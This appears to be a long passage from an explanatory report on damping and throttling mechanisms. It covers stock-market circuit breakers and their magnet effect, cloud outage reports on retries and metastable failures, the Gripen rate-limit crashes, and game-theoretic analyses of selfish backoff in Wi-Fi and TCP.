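Without a halt, the price S lies between the two groups' valuations and depends on their shares of total wealth. In the model, if the optimists own a share w of the wealth and value the stock at Sₒ, and the pessimists value it at Sₚ, then 1/S = w/Sₒ + (1 − w)/Sₚ. Suppose the optimists value the stock at $100 and own 80% of the wealth, while the pessimists value it at $90. The price without a halt is $97.83, but the price at the moment of closure is $90. If each group owned half of the wealth, the price without a halt would be $94.74, so the drop would be smaller. This explains why the halt destabilises the price more when the pessimists are less wealthy, a finding that surprised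 Chen and colleagues.

The extra volatility makes the index more likely to reach the threshold. To estimate by how much, suppose the index follows a random walk with no trend, and its changes over the next hour have a standard deviation of 1%, or 1.5% if traders fear a halt.

| Distance to the threshold | Chance of reaching it within the hour, normal volatility | Chance with 50% more volatility |
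|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.006% | 0.8% |
| 2% | 4.6% | 18% |
| 1% | 32% | 50% |
| 0.5% | 62% | 74% |
| 0.1% | 92% | 95% |

The difference is small far from the threshold, large at a moderate distance, and small again when a halt is almost certain anyway. Chen and colleagues find the same pattern in their model, where volatility rises as the price approaches the threshold. They conclude that an exchange that sets its threshold using price records from before it introduced halts can badly underestimate how often halts will occur.

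The model also shows why people can honestly disagree about whether a halt worked. A tighter threshold reduces the typical gap between a day's highest and lowest price and makes very large gaps rarer, but it also makes medium-sized gaps more common and increases the typical volatility within the day. A regulator who looks only at the typical gap would call the halt a success and miss the rise in volatility.

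### When a halt makes investors better or worse off

In the 2017 draft, a halt reduces welfare because it prevents investors from sharing risk. In the published article, Chen and colleagues find that a halt can raise or lower overall welfare, depending on how much trading serves to share risk and how much is irrational speculation.

Two bets on a fair coin illustrate the difference. In the first, two investors each have $100 and face opposite risks from their other business. Heads would leave one with $120 and the other with $80, and tails would do the reverse. If they agree that whoever gains will pay the other $20, both keep $100 for certain. The agreement is worth about $2 to each, because investors with the model's logarithmic utility value an even chance of $120 or $80 at √(120 × 80), or about $98.

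In the second case, neither investor has any risk to start with, but one believes that heads has a 60% chance and the other believes the same of tails, so each is happy to bet $20. The bet creates the risk that the first pair got rid of, and judged by the true odds, it leaves each investor about $2 worse off.

A halt does harm if it prevents the first deal and good if it prevents the second. An exchange would see the same volume and payments for both, so a price-based threshold cannot distinguish them.

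### China's four days with a circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide halt on 1 January 2016, after its CSI 300 share index had lost 45% between June and August 2015. A move of 5% from the previous close would stop trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% would close the market for the day. Jian and colleagues give the times of what followed:

| | 4 January 2016 | 7 January 2016 |
|---|---|---|
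| Fall reaches 5%, 15-minute halt | 1:12 p.m. | 9:42 a.m. |
| Fall reaches 7%, market closes | 1:33 p.m. | 9:58 a.m. |
| Trading time out of a normal 240 minutes | About 138 minutes | About 13 minutes |

The market closed within seven minutes of the restart on the first day, and after about one minute on 7 January. The regulator announced that same day that it would suspend the rule, which had applied for only four trading days.

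The two thresholds were only two percentage points apart, so after the first halt, traders knew that a further fall of that size would keep them from trading until the next morning. Under the model, the pull toward a threshold should be strongest when the threshold is close and the closure it triggers is long.

The United States had seen a milder version of this on 27 October 1997, as Chen and colleagues recount. Trading stopped for 30 minutes at 2:36 p.m. after the Dow Jones index fell 350 points. Prices fell quickly after the restart, and the market closed at 3:30 p.m. when the index was down 550 points. Because the thresholds were set in points, they had become tighter as the index rose, and 350 points was only 4.54% that day. Regulators then switched to much wider thresholds set in percentages, which now stand at 7%, 13% and 20%.

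Neither episode proves that the halt caused the second fall, because a market that is falling for a good reason will also keep falling after a pause. Jian and colleagues argue that there was no major economic news in China during those four days. That is debatable, since a survey on 4 January showed Chinese manufacturing shrinking, and on 7 January the central bank set an unusually low reference rate for the yuan.

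### Why studies of the magnet effect disagree

Xiang and Lu (2023), in *Magnet effects of circuit breakers in electronic order‐driven markets*, studied the Chinese episode using more than 30 million observations of trading in individual shares around all four triggers. Share prices tended to fall further as the index approached a threshold. This held after they accounted for each share's own price limits and for trend-following traders. The effect was stronger before the 7% closure than before the 15-minute halt, as the model would predict. It was also stronger for risky, widely followed and thinly traded shares.

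Jian and colleagues studied index futures minute by minute and found that sudden price jumps became more likely as the market neared the halt threshold. The price was no more likely to fall, and ordinary volatility stayed about the same. There were 13 jumps in 2,700 minutes before the rule took effect and 10 in 624 minutes while it applied, and the later jumps were more than twice as large on average. In an earlier period when the index fell far enough that the rule, had it existed, would have triggered a halt, the distance from that level did not predict jumps.

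Near the threshold for a halt, demand for immediate trades rose sharply, but the quantity on offer at the best prices did not change much. This supports the idea that sellers hurried to get out before trading stopped, while buyers did not withdraw.

The two studies are less contradictory than they appear. Jian and colleagues excluded all data after each day's first halt to avoid bias from the halt itself. This left out the approach to the 7% closure, where Xiang and Lu found the strongest pull. Futures on the main index also trade far more easily than a small company's shares. Finally, Jian and colleagues' volatility measure is designed to exclude jumps, so if fear of a halt shows up as sudden drops, only their jump test can detect it.

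Both studies rest on few events. The thirty million observations come from two crashes in one week. At the earlier rate, about three jumps would have occurred in 624 minutes, so the ten observed are unlikely to be pure chance, but something else about those days might have caused them.

Because halts are rare in the United States, Chen's group studied how trading changed as the index approached the next halt threshold. Vereckey explains in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers* that they measured this distance in E-mini trading data from 2013 to 2020, which gives many more observations than the Chinese data. As the distance shrank, volatility and trading volume rose, and large falls became more likely than large rises. Volatility usually rises after a large fall even in markets without halts, so part of this pattern can be explained without a magnet effect. Stronger evidence for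 the effect is that the increase in volatility accelerated close to the threshold.

Older studies mostly concern price limits on single securities, and they too disagree. Jian and colleagues list three that found no magnet effect and several that did. The rules in each market probably explain some of this, because traders have little reason to rush if the wait is short or another market stays open. Among the three that found no effect, Abad and Pascual (2007) studied Spain, where a share that reaches its limit goes into an auction lasting about five minutes, and Berkman and Steenbeek (1998) studied Japanese index futures in Osaka, which traders could also buy and sell in Singapore. Cho and others (2003) found an effect in Taiwan, where a share could stay stuck at its limit for the rest of the day.

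| Study | Data | Result near the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Xiang and Lu | Chinese shares, four triggers in January 2016 | Further price falls, strongest before the closure for the day |
| Jian and colleagues | Chinese index futures, approach to the first halt only | More price jumps; no change in trend or ordinary volatility |
| Chen and colleagues | US index futures, 2013–2020 | Higher volatility and volume, larger risk of sharp falls |

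The five-second pause of 2010 fits this explanation. Traders lose very little by being locked out for five seconds, and few could have foreseen the pause, because its trigger depended on stop-loss orders that other traders could not see.

### Wider thresholds and other triggers

One response to the magnet effect is to keep the halt but set the threshold further away. Chen told Vereckey that the threshold should depend on how much prices normally move, and that a country like China needs a wider band than the United States. If daily changes are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2.5%, a fall of at least 5%, or two standard deviations, would happen about once in 44 trading days. Prices would come close enough for the magnet effect to act on them even more often. In a market with a standard deviation of 1%, a fall of 7% is far outside the usual range. But a wide threshold does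 nothing about a smaller crash, such as the one in May 2010.

Chen also advised regulators to look for direct signs that trading has broken down, instead of relying on price alone. Market-wide halts stopped US trading four times in ten days in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Chen saw no obvious signs of dysfunction as the index approached the threshold for a halt, and thought the market would probably have managed without the halts. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy noted that prices fell steeply just before the halts and that the falls appeared to accelerate. The acceleration could have been a magnet effect or just very bad news arriving quickly.

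A halt can also be triggered by volatility. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* derives the magnet effect from a different mathematical model, in which traders continually estimate the chance of a halt and their estimates feed back into the price. In that model, a halt triggered at a set level of volatility has weaker side effects than one triggered at a set price. The idea is still theoretical. In practice, traders could try to predict a volatility trigger too, and it might halt a market during a sharp recovery.

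Other economists think that halts can prevent panic. *Circuit breakers and market runs* (Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter, 2024) models a run, in which investors sell only because they fear that others will sell first. The model has two periods and a dealer who pays less for each additional share. Some investors who don't yet need cash sell in the first period, in case many people need it in the second. If that need never arises, their sales were unnecessary. A halt in the first period prevents these sales, but it also stops investors who need cash at that moment from selling. According to the journal's summary of the paper, a regulator may be unable to tell the two kinds of seller apart. Bongaerts and colleagues therefore propose a halt that becomes stricter when the expected damage from a run is greatest, which requires estimates of how likely a shortage of buyers is now and later.

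The effect of a halt also depends on the information investors receive during it. Magnani and Munro tested the popular argument that a halt gives investors time to cool off. In their laboratory market, participants feared a future shortage of buyers and received news about whether it was real. Halts could improve the outcome when the news was reliable, because people used the time to learn, but could make trading behaviour worse when the news was poor. A 15-minute pause may therefore help more after a faulty order, which an exchange can explain within minutes, than in a pandemic, when the uncertainty lasts much longer.

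In a study of simulated markets, *Comparing effects of price limit and circuit breaker in stock exchanges*, Mizuta and Yagi (2023) compared a halt with a price limit, which lets trading continue but only within a band. The two had basically the same effect when their price range and time setting were the same. The price limit was less effective when its time setting was shorter than the time traders' unfilled orders took to expire, probably because unfilled sell orders were still in the market when the band moved and immediately pushed the price down again. Mizuta and Yagi prefer the halt only for individual stocks that fall because of erroneous orders. Faulty programs do not sell early in anticipation of a halt, so the result provides little evidence about the magnet effect.

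### Delayed trades and delayed prices

The direct drawback of a halt is that people cannot trade. A 15-minute halt takes up about 4% of a US trading day, while the closure on 7 January 2016 took up about 95% of a Chinese trading day. An investor who has to raise cash that day to repay a loan or meet a client's withdrawal may have to sell something else, which can spread the fall in prices to a market that is still open.

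Halts also delay price discovery, the process by which trading combines scattered information into a single price. According to the MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy, stoppages generally make markets less efficient, often by postponing price movements and the volatility that goes with them. If news has cut a company's value by 10%, a halt after a 5% fall leaves everyone with an outdated price. Firms that use this price to value a fund or decide how much collateral a borrower must provide will get those amounts wrong until trading resumes.

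This drawback is hard to measure because a closed market produces no prices. After the early closure of October 1997, the US market stabilised the next day. The halt may have stopped a panic, or the fall may have been nearly over and the halt merely kept buyers out for the last half hour.

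## What incident reports show

After a large outage, cloud companies often publish an account that gives the time of each failure and attempted repair. These accounts cover far bigger systems than a laboratory test can, and the engineers' successive repair attempts sometimes amount to a rough experiment.

### Two loops in the AWS outage of October 2025

At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time on 19 October 2025, customers in Amazon's Northern Virginia cloud region lost access to the database DynamoDB. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), two copies of one program had interfered with each other. The program updates the address records that tell other software where to find the database. Each copy checks only once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the last one. One copy was so slow that its check was out of date by the time it wrote the record, so it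 replaced a newer plan with an old one. The other copy, which was clearing out old plans, then deleted that one and left the record empty. Engineers had to repair the record because the automation could not.

They had restored the records by 2:25 a.m. The trigger was gone, but two loops kept parts of the cloud from working for much of the day.

The first loop arose in EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. Its management program holds a lease on each physical machine and checks on the machine every few minutes. These checks depend on DynamoDB, so the leases gradually expired during the outage. Programs already running on a machine kept running, but a machine without a lease could not take new ones. At 2:25 a.m. the manager began to renew all the leases. There were so many that the attempts timed out before they finished, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. This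 was a metastable failure, like that of the simulated server whose long queue filled with expired requests.

The engineers had no established procedure for this, and their first attempts to fix it failed. At 4:14 a.m. they throttled incoming work and began restarting some of the manager's hosts, which emptied the queues. By 5:28 a.m. every machine had a lease again. The loop had blocked recovery for almost two hours, and the fix took 74 minutes. Because the engineers throttled and restarted together, it is impossible to tell whether either step alone would have been enough.

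The second loop began with the backlog left by the first. The program that distributes network settings to new virtual servers had fallen behind. Amazon's load balancers, which spread incoming connections over many machines, put new servers into service before their settings had arrived. Health checks on healthy machines then alternated between failing and passing, so the machines were repeatedly removed from service and brought back.

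This flapping overloaded the system that runs the checks. The late checks triggered automatic failover, which moves traffic out of a zone (a separate group of data centres). Customers' connections failed wherever the remaining capacity was too small. Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off automatic failover, which returned all the healthy machines to service and ended the connection errors.

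Hysteresis would have reduced the flapping. Suppose a check on a healthy machine fails half the time. If one failure removes the machine and one pass returns it, the machine is out of service half the time. If removal takes three failures in a row and one pass still returns it, the machine is out an eighth of the time. The drawback is that a dead machine keeps receiving connections for two more checks.

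### The announced remedies and the cost of throttling

AWS announced several changes after the outage, and most of them correspond to a damping tool.

| Announced change | Kind of tool | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on the capacity one load balancer may remove in a failover | Output bound | Removal of healthy machines |
| Throttling of incoming work according to queue length | Rate limit | Backlog of network settings |
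| Address automation off worldwide until repaired | Kill switch, operated by people | Faulty address records |
| New test of the lease manager's recovery | None | Lease loop |

The company calls the first change a "velocity control mechanism", which suggests a rate limit, but describes it as a limit on the amount of capacity removed. Suppose a load balancer has 100 units of capacity in each of three zones and a load of 180. If false alarms remove two zones, only 100 units are left. A cap of one zone leaves 200, which is enough. But if two zones have really failed, the cap keeps one of them in service, and about half the connections go to failed machines.

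The throttle in the second row applies to the distribution of network settings. For the lease loop, which had blocked recovery the longest without any progress, the company announced only a test, with no throttle. That may be reasonable, since a test could show which throttle is needed.

Throttling during the outage lasted from 4:14 a.m. until 1:50 p.m. For over eight of those hours, the leases were back in place, yet many customers who tried to launch a server got a message that they had exceeded their request limit. Engineers relaxed the throttle gradually, starting at 11:23 a.m. A sudden release might well have restarted one of the loops. However, AWS doesn't report how many launches the throttle refused, so an outsider cannot judge whether a faster release would have been worth the risk.

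The shortage of new servers also affected other services. Lambda, which runs customers' short programs on demand, lost machines because of failed health checks and could not replace them, so its operators throttled background jobs to keep capacity for calls with a user waiting. Some data-warehouse clusters also needed replacement machines. The last of these clusters became available again at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, more than 14 hours after server launches had returned to normal.

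Until engineers switched failover back on at 2:09 p.m., no automatic rule would have moved traffic out of a zone that had really failed. The company reported no such failure during the four and a half hours it was off.

### Restarts and releases that arrive together

On 12 June 2025, Google Cloud had an outage in which recovery took longer because a damping tool was missing. *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), from the status page of Ventrata, a Google Cloud customer, reprints Google's report. A policy change with blank fields reached every region within seconds and crashed Service Control, the program that checks each request for permission and quota. Google's engineers had a prepared switch for turning off the faulty part and applied it everywhere within 40 minutes.

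Smaller regions recovered first. In some larger regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database table they depended on. Google wrote that Service Control lacked appropriate backoff with jitter. Engineers limited how many copies could start and sent some traffic to other databases. Full recovery in us-central-1 took up to about 2 hours and 40 minutes.

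The comparison between regions supports the explanation. All of them ran the same program with the same fault and no backoff, but the surge overwhelmed the database only where many copies restarted. This is not proof, because large regions differ from small ones in other ways.

Google promised to check that all its systems use randomised backoff, which suggests it did not yet know which ones lacked it. It also promised to roll out global data changes gradually, and to let requests through when a policy check breaks. As a result, quota changes will take longer to reach every region, and customers may exceed their quotas while the check is broken.

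Microsoft's cloud had a similar surge in February 2026. According to Azure (2026), an automated job had wrongly blocked access to files that virtual machines need when they start. When engineers restored access, many operations that had been stuck for hours resumed at the same time. These operations overloaded the service that issues credentials to customers' programs in the East US region, and automatic retries added to the load. A routing mechanism designed to keep the service available then sent the retries to West US, where they overloaded the same service.

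The engineers added capacity at 00:50 and again at 02:00 UTC, but retries kept arriving faster than the service could handle them. At 03:55 they began to remove all traffic, and half an hour later they started to let it back in gradually. The backlog was gone by 06:05. Because adding capacity had already failed twice, the recovery is better evidence that reducing load helped than a single successful repair would be. Removing all traffic also did little further harm, since the service was already failing.

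Retries can also bring an outage back. In an early account of an incident on 29 May 2026, Azure (2026) reports that services began to recover at 12:40 UTC. By 14:40 engineers had determined that retry traffic had overloaded the system again. At 16:30 they found the source of most of the retries and moved it to a separate group of servers, where the retries could continue without affecting anyone else. Service returned 35 minutes later.

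Pausing updates can cause a surge when the pause ends, because overdue updates accumulate. If 50 machines a day are due for an update and a pause lasts 20 days, 1,000 are waiting when it ends. Microsoft's network gateways connect customers' own networks to the cloud, and a temporary restriction on updating them expired on 30 September 2026. According to Azure (2026), many gateways restarted within a short period and requested their settings from one shared service per region. An earlier change had made each request slower to process, and the existing throttles did not protect the service well enough.

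Some gateways lost their connections because both halves of a redundant pair restarted before either had its settings. After about 30 minutes of failed attempts, they switched to a locally stored copy of their last working settings and reconnected without human help. The wait needlessly delayed a good fallback, although a gateway that falls back too readily could run on outdated settings. Microsoft plans to resume paused updates in stages in future.

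In October 2026, a data centre in Google's London region lost power. Workloads moved automatically to the two neighbouring zones and filled them, which caused errors for customers whose own zone had power. When the damaged zone was ready again, engineers damped the return by hand, letting traffic back in gradually, and Google Cloud (2026) credits this with clearing the backlog smoothly. The gradual return began at 11:45 British time, and most services were fully available by 12:11, so it delayed them by at most 26 minutes. Nobody knows whether an immediate return would have caused a second overload.

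### Safety checks that measured the wrong thing

Many cloud services restart an instance (a running copy of a program) when it fails an automatic health check. This rule is a kill threshold, and on 29 September 2026 one kept a Microsoft service down for most of the working day. The service supplies account data for the OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts in Sweden. A routine deployment at a busy time emptied the caches that normally answer most requests, traffic rose to about 20 times its usual level, and the instances ran out of network connections.

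The health check tested whether an instance could reach its database. The database was healthy, but instances with no free connections failed the check and restarted, which left fewer instances to share the load. If ten instances each run at 80% of capacity and two restart, the other eight are at full capacity. If a third restarts, the remaining seven receive 114% of the load they can handle.

Engineers added instances, memory and computing power, but the outage continued. At 15:40 UTC they changed the check so that it no longer depended on a remote connection. Restarts stopped, and service had recovered by 15:58, nearly six hours after customers first had problems. Azure attributes the length of the outage mainly to the check. The timing supports this, though engineers had also been adding resources and restarting instances since 15:00, which may have helped. A weakness of the revised check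 is that an instance now stays in service even when its own fault prevents it from reaching the database.

The London power cut began with a similar error. The site had two power feeds, and technicians had disconnected one for repairs. When the other failed, the controller for the emergency generators did not start them, because its sensor was on the supply side of the open switch and still measured voltage on the disconnected feed. Since power appeared to be available, an interlock, a rule that blocks an action while some condition holds, also prevented staff from transferring the load remotely. The batteries lasted only minutes. According to Google Cloud, the backup controller ran the same logic on the same sensors.

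### A survey of metastable failures

Huang and colleagues deliberately caused a metastable failure in the database MongoDB and searched hundreds of public incident reports for others. They describe 22 cases at 11 organisations, 21 from public sources and one from inside Twitter, where some of the researchers worked. At least 4 of the 15 major AWS outages in the preceding decade were metastable failures.

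Retries sustained more than half of the 21 public incidents. In the others, the sustaining causes included growing queues, resource-intensive error handling and servers that repeatedly chose a new leader. About 45% of the triggers were engineers' errors or hidden bugs, and about 35% were surges in load. Many incidents had more than one trigger.

Eighteen of the cases have stated durations, which range from about ten minutes to just over three days, with a median of 5.6 hours. In more than 55% of cases, operators recovered by shedding load, which means throttling or dropping requests or otherwise reducing the work. In other cases, they restarted servers to clear the queues or changed a setting.

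The share of load shedding is high partly because of how the survey selected failures. Huang and colleagues treated heavy load shedding as one sign that a failure was metastable, so they were less likely to include failures that ended in another way. They also had to use their own judgement where a report was vague, and they mark several cases as only plausible. The selection method probably had less effect on the share of failures sustained by retries, but that share covers only metastable failures that became public, so it doesn't measure how often retries cause trouble in general.

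Some remedies made the next failure worse. After an incident at the music service Spotify in April 2013, engineers added detailed logging to the error-handling code to understand the retries better. In June another surge set off retries, and the extra logging increased the work each retry required, which strengthened the feedback loop.

Amazon's engineers drew a questionable lesson from a 2014 outage of its SimpleDB database. Storage servers had repeatedly contacted an overloaded locking service, then given up and taken themselves out of use. The engineers blamed the slow recovery on the servers giving up, and decided that servers should keep retrying. Huang and colleagues point out that unlimited retries can worsen such an overload. About a year later, another Amazon database, DynamoDB, had a similar outage in which storage servers kept retrying. It is unclear whether the earlier decision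 influenced DynamoDB's design.

### Selection and self-reporting

Cloud operators choose which failures to describe. AWS promises a public summary for events with broad and significant customer impact, and lists 18 such events between April 2011 and October 2025. Disturbances that a damping tool stopped early do not appear on a list like this.

Incident reports can hide even a very large benefit from jitter because they leave out the restarts that went well. Suppose operators restart 10,000 groups of servers with jitter and 10 without it, and one restart of each kind ends in an outage. The public reports would describe one failure with jitter and one without, although the risk was 1,000 times higher without it. Measuring the benefit would require operators to also publish the number of uneventful restarts of each kind.

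The operator also decides what counts as the cause. Google published two reports on an outage in Oregon on 20 August 2026, in which fibre-optic maintenance had reduced network capacity. The preliminary report (Google Cloud's *Service Health*, 2026) lists "cascading retries" among the ways the problem spread. The corresponding passage in the final report, published three days later, lists packet loss, throttling and delay. The final report mentions increased retries only under the effects on customers. A survey based on the cause sections of final reports would probably not count this outage as a retry failure.

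Outsiders can rarely check the reasoning in incident reports. Google wrote that a feature flag, a switch for introducing new code gradually, would have revealed the June 2025 fault during testing. In *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (Surfing Complexity, 2025), the engineer Lorin Hochstein asks how Google can know this. The faulty code had been in production for two weeks without any problem because nothing had caused it to run. A flag would have helped only if somebody had then tested that code, and outside readers do not know whether anybody would have.

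Most of the remedies in these reports are plans. After the February 2026 outage, Microsoft promised stronger throttling that month, better retry behaviour by June and better separation of regions by July. It scheduled better throttling for June 2027 for the gateway service that failed in September. None of these reports includes a test of the new throttle against the load that caused the outage. Isaacs and colleagues reproduced such a failure with simulations and dummy services, which could also be used to test a remedy before another outage. Changes that engineers make during an outage have somewhat better support, because they at least preceded the recovery.

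### The Gripen accidents

Investigators independent of the manufacturer examine serious aviation accidents. In one well-documented case, a rate limit contributed to two crashes of the Saab JAS 39 Gripen, a Swedish fighter. The Gripen is unstable in pitch at low speeds, so a computer has to adjust its control surfaces constantly. The pilot's commands go through the same computer, so the loop contains both a person and a controller responding to the aircraft's movements.

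On 2 February 1989 the first prototype of Saab's Gripen fighter, flown by Lars Rådeström, pitched up and down as it came in to land at Linköping and crashed on the runway. Saab revised the control software, but on 8 August 1993 Rådeström lost control of a production Gripen during a display over Stockholm. He ejected, and the aircraft fell on an island in the city without killing anyone.

Sweden's accident investigators attributed the second crash to large, rapid stick movements combined with a control system that responded strongly to them. Together they demanded faster movement than the control surfaces could deliver, so the surfaces lagged behind the pilot's commands. The computer's stabilising corrections, which an unstable aircraft needs without delay, used the same surfaces and also arrived late. A rate limit had done little harm in the American flight test, which used a stable aircraft.

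Saab and the Swedish procurement agency had known that such stick movements could cause growing oscillations, but they considered this so unlikely that they had not warned the pilots.

Saab could not remove the limit, because the hydraulic machinery that moves the surfaces has a maximum speed. In 1996, the engineers Rundqwist and Ståhl-Gunnarsson described a redesign that reduces the lag. The software compares the limiter's input with its output and feeds the difference back, much as anti-windup does for integral action. The surface then reverses at about the same time as the demand, even if it has not caught up.

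Suppose a surface can move at up to 50 degrees per second. The demand rises at 100 degrees per second for 0.4 seconds, to 40 degrees, then falls back to zero at the same rate. The table compares an ordinary limiter with an idealised version of the redesign.

| | Ordinary limiter | Idealised redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before the surface reverses | 0.13 s | 0 s |
| Largest deflection | 27° | 20° |
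| Deflection when the demand is back at zero | 13° | 0° |

The pilot gets a smaller response in exchange for better timing. The idealised version also works only when the demand rises and falls at the same rate. If the pilot moves the stick quickly in one direction and slowly back, a surface that copied only the direction of the demand would end up in the wrong position. The actual design therefore has to gradually return the surface to the position that the pilot and the computer command.

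## Game theory and experiments on counterparts that adapt

When engineers redesign a controller's software, a rival seller or another company's client program might change its behavior in response, unlike an aircraft's control surface. Many damping tools also give the controller that waits slower service while making the server less crowded for everyone else, so an owner who notices this has a reason to stop waiting.

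### The backoff game

Suppose an overloaded server has just refused requests from two clients, and each client can back off or retry at once. If both back off, the overload clears and each gets an answer worth 6 after a short wait. If only one retries at once, it takes the free capacity and gets an immediate answer worth 10, while the other waits longer for an answer worth 3. If both retry at once, the server stays congested and each gets an answer worth 4.

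| | B backs off | B retries at once |
|---|---|---|
| A backs off | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 3, B gets 10 |
| A retries at once | A gets 10, B gets 3 | A gets 4, B gets 4 |

A does better by retrying whatever B does. It gets 10 instead of 6 if B doesn't retry, and 4 instead of 3 if B does. The same is true for B, so both retry and get 4, although both would have gotten 6 if neither had retried. Game theorists call a set of choices a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing only its own choice. Here the only equilibrium is for both to retry.

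Mutual restraint is an equilibrium only if a client that retries immediately while the other waits gets no more than it would by waiting too. Making collisions more harmful does not change what a client gains by retrying alone. If two simultaneous retries crashed the server and left both clients with nothing, a client facing an impatient one would do best to back off and accept a payoff of 3. But a client facing a patient one would still gain by retrying immediately, so one client would retry and the other would back off.

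Repeated interaction can encourage restraint. Suppose each client backs off until the other fails to, then retries at once in every later round. The first client to breach this pattern gains 4 in that round but loses 2 in each later round, so a breach brings no net gain if the clients will meet at least twice more on average. Two programs that share a server all day easily meet this condition. But each must be able to detect what the other did, and a client among thousands usually can't identify which others caused the congestion.

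### Selfish backoff in wireless networks

Wi-Fi depends on this kind of restraint. Nearby devices share a radio channel, and if two transmit at once, both packets are lost, so each device waits a random number of short time slots before transmitting. After each collision, the device doubles its range of possible waits, called the contention window. In *On Selfish Behavior in CSMA/CA Networks*, Čagalj, Ganeriwal and colleagues studied owners who tamper with this rule to get more of the channel.

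In their model, a cheating device keeps its window fixed at W, even after a collision, and transmits in each slot with probability 2/(W + 1). They simulated 20 devices within range of each other, one of which cheated. The smaller the cheater's window, the more data it got through, at the expense of the other 19.

If two cheaters both use a window of 3, each transmits in half of all slots and is alone on the channel in a quarter of all slots. If one reduces its window to 1, it transmits in every slot and succeeds in half of them, while the other never succeeds. If both do this, every packet collides.

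Čagalj and colleagues prove that at least one cheater has a window of 1 in every equilibrium of the one-round game. If only one does, it has the channel to itself, but if two or more do, the network collapses. They consider collapse more likely. This may be because, in their model, a cheater whose rival already transmits in every slot gets nothing through whatever it does, so it loses nothing by doing the same. Lukyanenko, Falko and Gurtov, in *N-Player Game in a Multiple Access Channel is Selfish*, also find an equilibrium in which no player gets a packet through.

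The threat of collapse gives cheaters a reason to cooperate, and Čagalj and colleagues designed a penalty that makes cooperation stable. Each device measures how much data every other device gets through. If another device gets noticeably more through than the observer, the observer jams some of its packets until the two are equal, so cheating brings no advantage. To find the best common window, one device transmits slightly less often, and the penalties force the others to follow. The devices repeat this until transmitting less often no longer improves their throughput.

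The penalty needs a tolerance because throughput also varies by chance. In a simulation of 30 devices with identical windows, one got 6% more data through than another without cheating. A 5% tolerance would sometimes penalize devices that weren't cheating, while a 20% tolerance would miss mild cheating. The tolerance is itself a dead band, so a device set to stay just under a 20% tolerance can take 19% more than the others indefinitely.

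The design also assumes that every device can hear every other, that all devices always have data to send, and that none can fake its identity. The last assumption matters most for a penalty, because a device that could change its identity would escape punishment.

### Selfish senders on the Internet

TCP, one of the Internet's main transport protocols, also depends on senders restraining themselves. A sender gradually increases the amount of data it has in transit, usually by one packet per round trip, and halves it when a packet is lost. Akella, Seshan and colleagues (2002) asked in *Selfish Behavior and Stability of the Internet* what would happen if every sender chose the size of the increase and the size of the cut in its own interest. Each sender's payoff in this game is its goodput, the data it delivers minus the data it has to resend (Christin, Grossklags and Chuang, 2004, *Near rationality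 and competitive equilibria in networked systems*).

The efficiency of the selfish equilibrium depended on how senders recovered from losses. With routers that simply discard packets when their queue is full, the equilibrium was reasonably efficient under an older version of TCP called Reno but very inefficient under a newer one called SACK. Reno senders recover poorly when they lose several packets at once and often have to stop and wait, so they lose part of what they gain by sending aggressively. SACK senders learn exactly which packets are missing, so they recover faster and have less reason to hold back.

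For SACK, the model gives a sender's goodput as

u = cα/(A + α)

where c is the capacity of the link, α is the sender's increase per round trip and A is the sum of everyone else's. A larger α always yields more, so no finite value is an equilibrium. Senders would effectively switch off congestion control.

That did not happen, even though SACK was spreading on the Internet when Christin and colleagues wrote. They suggest that senders accept a result close to their best. If n senders use the standard α of 1, one that raises its own α by K gains at most K/n of the link's capacity. With 100 senders, doubling α gains slightly less than 1% of the capacity.

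For the sender, though, this is a large gain. Its share was only 1%, so doubling α nearly doubles its speed. The better part of the explanation is probably the difficulty of making the change, which Akella and colleagues also proposed. Most users can't easily alter their computer's network software. This difficulty protects a damping tool only until somebody distributes a modified version, and it doesn't stop a company that writes its own client. *The Role of End-to-End Congestion Control* reports that researchers and operators have increasingly seen senders take more than their share.

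Akella and colleagues found that a simple rule in the routers, based on a method called CHOKe, could restore an efficient equilibrium. When the queue is long, the router compares each arriving packet with one it picks at random from the queue, and discards both if they belong to the same flow. An arriving packet therefore has a 50% chance of a match if its flow has half of the packets in the queue, compared with 1% if its flow has 1% of them. The router does not need to record how much each sender has sent.

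*Understanding CHOKe* calculates how much bandwidth a flow that ignores losses can get when it competes with many TCP flows. Its share of the link peaks at 1/(e + 1), or 26.9%, when it sends slightly more than the link can carry. If it sends still more, its share falls towards zero. A sender therefore gains nothing by raising its rate without limit, but it can find the peak by experimenting. With 99 TCP flows on the link, that peak is about 27 times an equal share.

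### How a counterpart can exploit each tool

In these games, a cheater breaks the damping rule. A counterpart can also follow the rule to the letter and still defeat it.

Suppose a server holds every request for a random time between 0 and W seconds, so clients can't skip the delay. A client can send n copies of its request and use whichever answer comes first. The chance that all n copies are still waiting after t seconds is (1 − t/W)ⁿ, and integrating this from 0 to W gives an average wait of W/(n + 1) for the first answer. Sending nine copies instead of one therefore cuts the average wait by 80%, from W/2 to W/10. If 1,000 clients each send nine copies and W is 10 seconds, the server receives 900 requests a second instead of 100. The delay was meant to protect the server from a surge, but the server now handles more requests in total than it would with no delay.

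Traders have the same incentive at venues that add a random delay to incoming orders so that the fastest trader doesn't always win. Among ten traders in a race, one who sends nine orders while the others send one each has a 50% chance of being first instead of 10%. If all ten send nine orders, each is back to 10% and the venue has 90 orders to process. A trader who wants 100 shares and sends nine orders risks buying 900, unless only 100 shares are for sale at that price and unfilled orders expire immediately. Duplication therefore works best in the races that the delay is meant to make fairer. This is a prediction from arithmetic, and only a venue's order records could show how many traders send duplicates.

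A dead band lets a counterpart stay just inside its edge without triggering a response. If a bookseller's program ignores rivals who are less than 5% cheaper, a rival can stay 4.9% cheaper indefinitely. The bookseller accepted small errors on the assumption that they would be random and roughly cancel out, but the rival keeps them all in the same direction.

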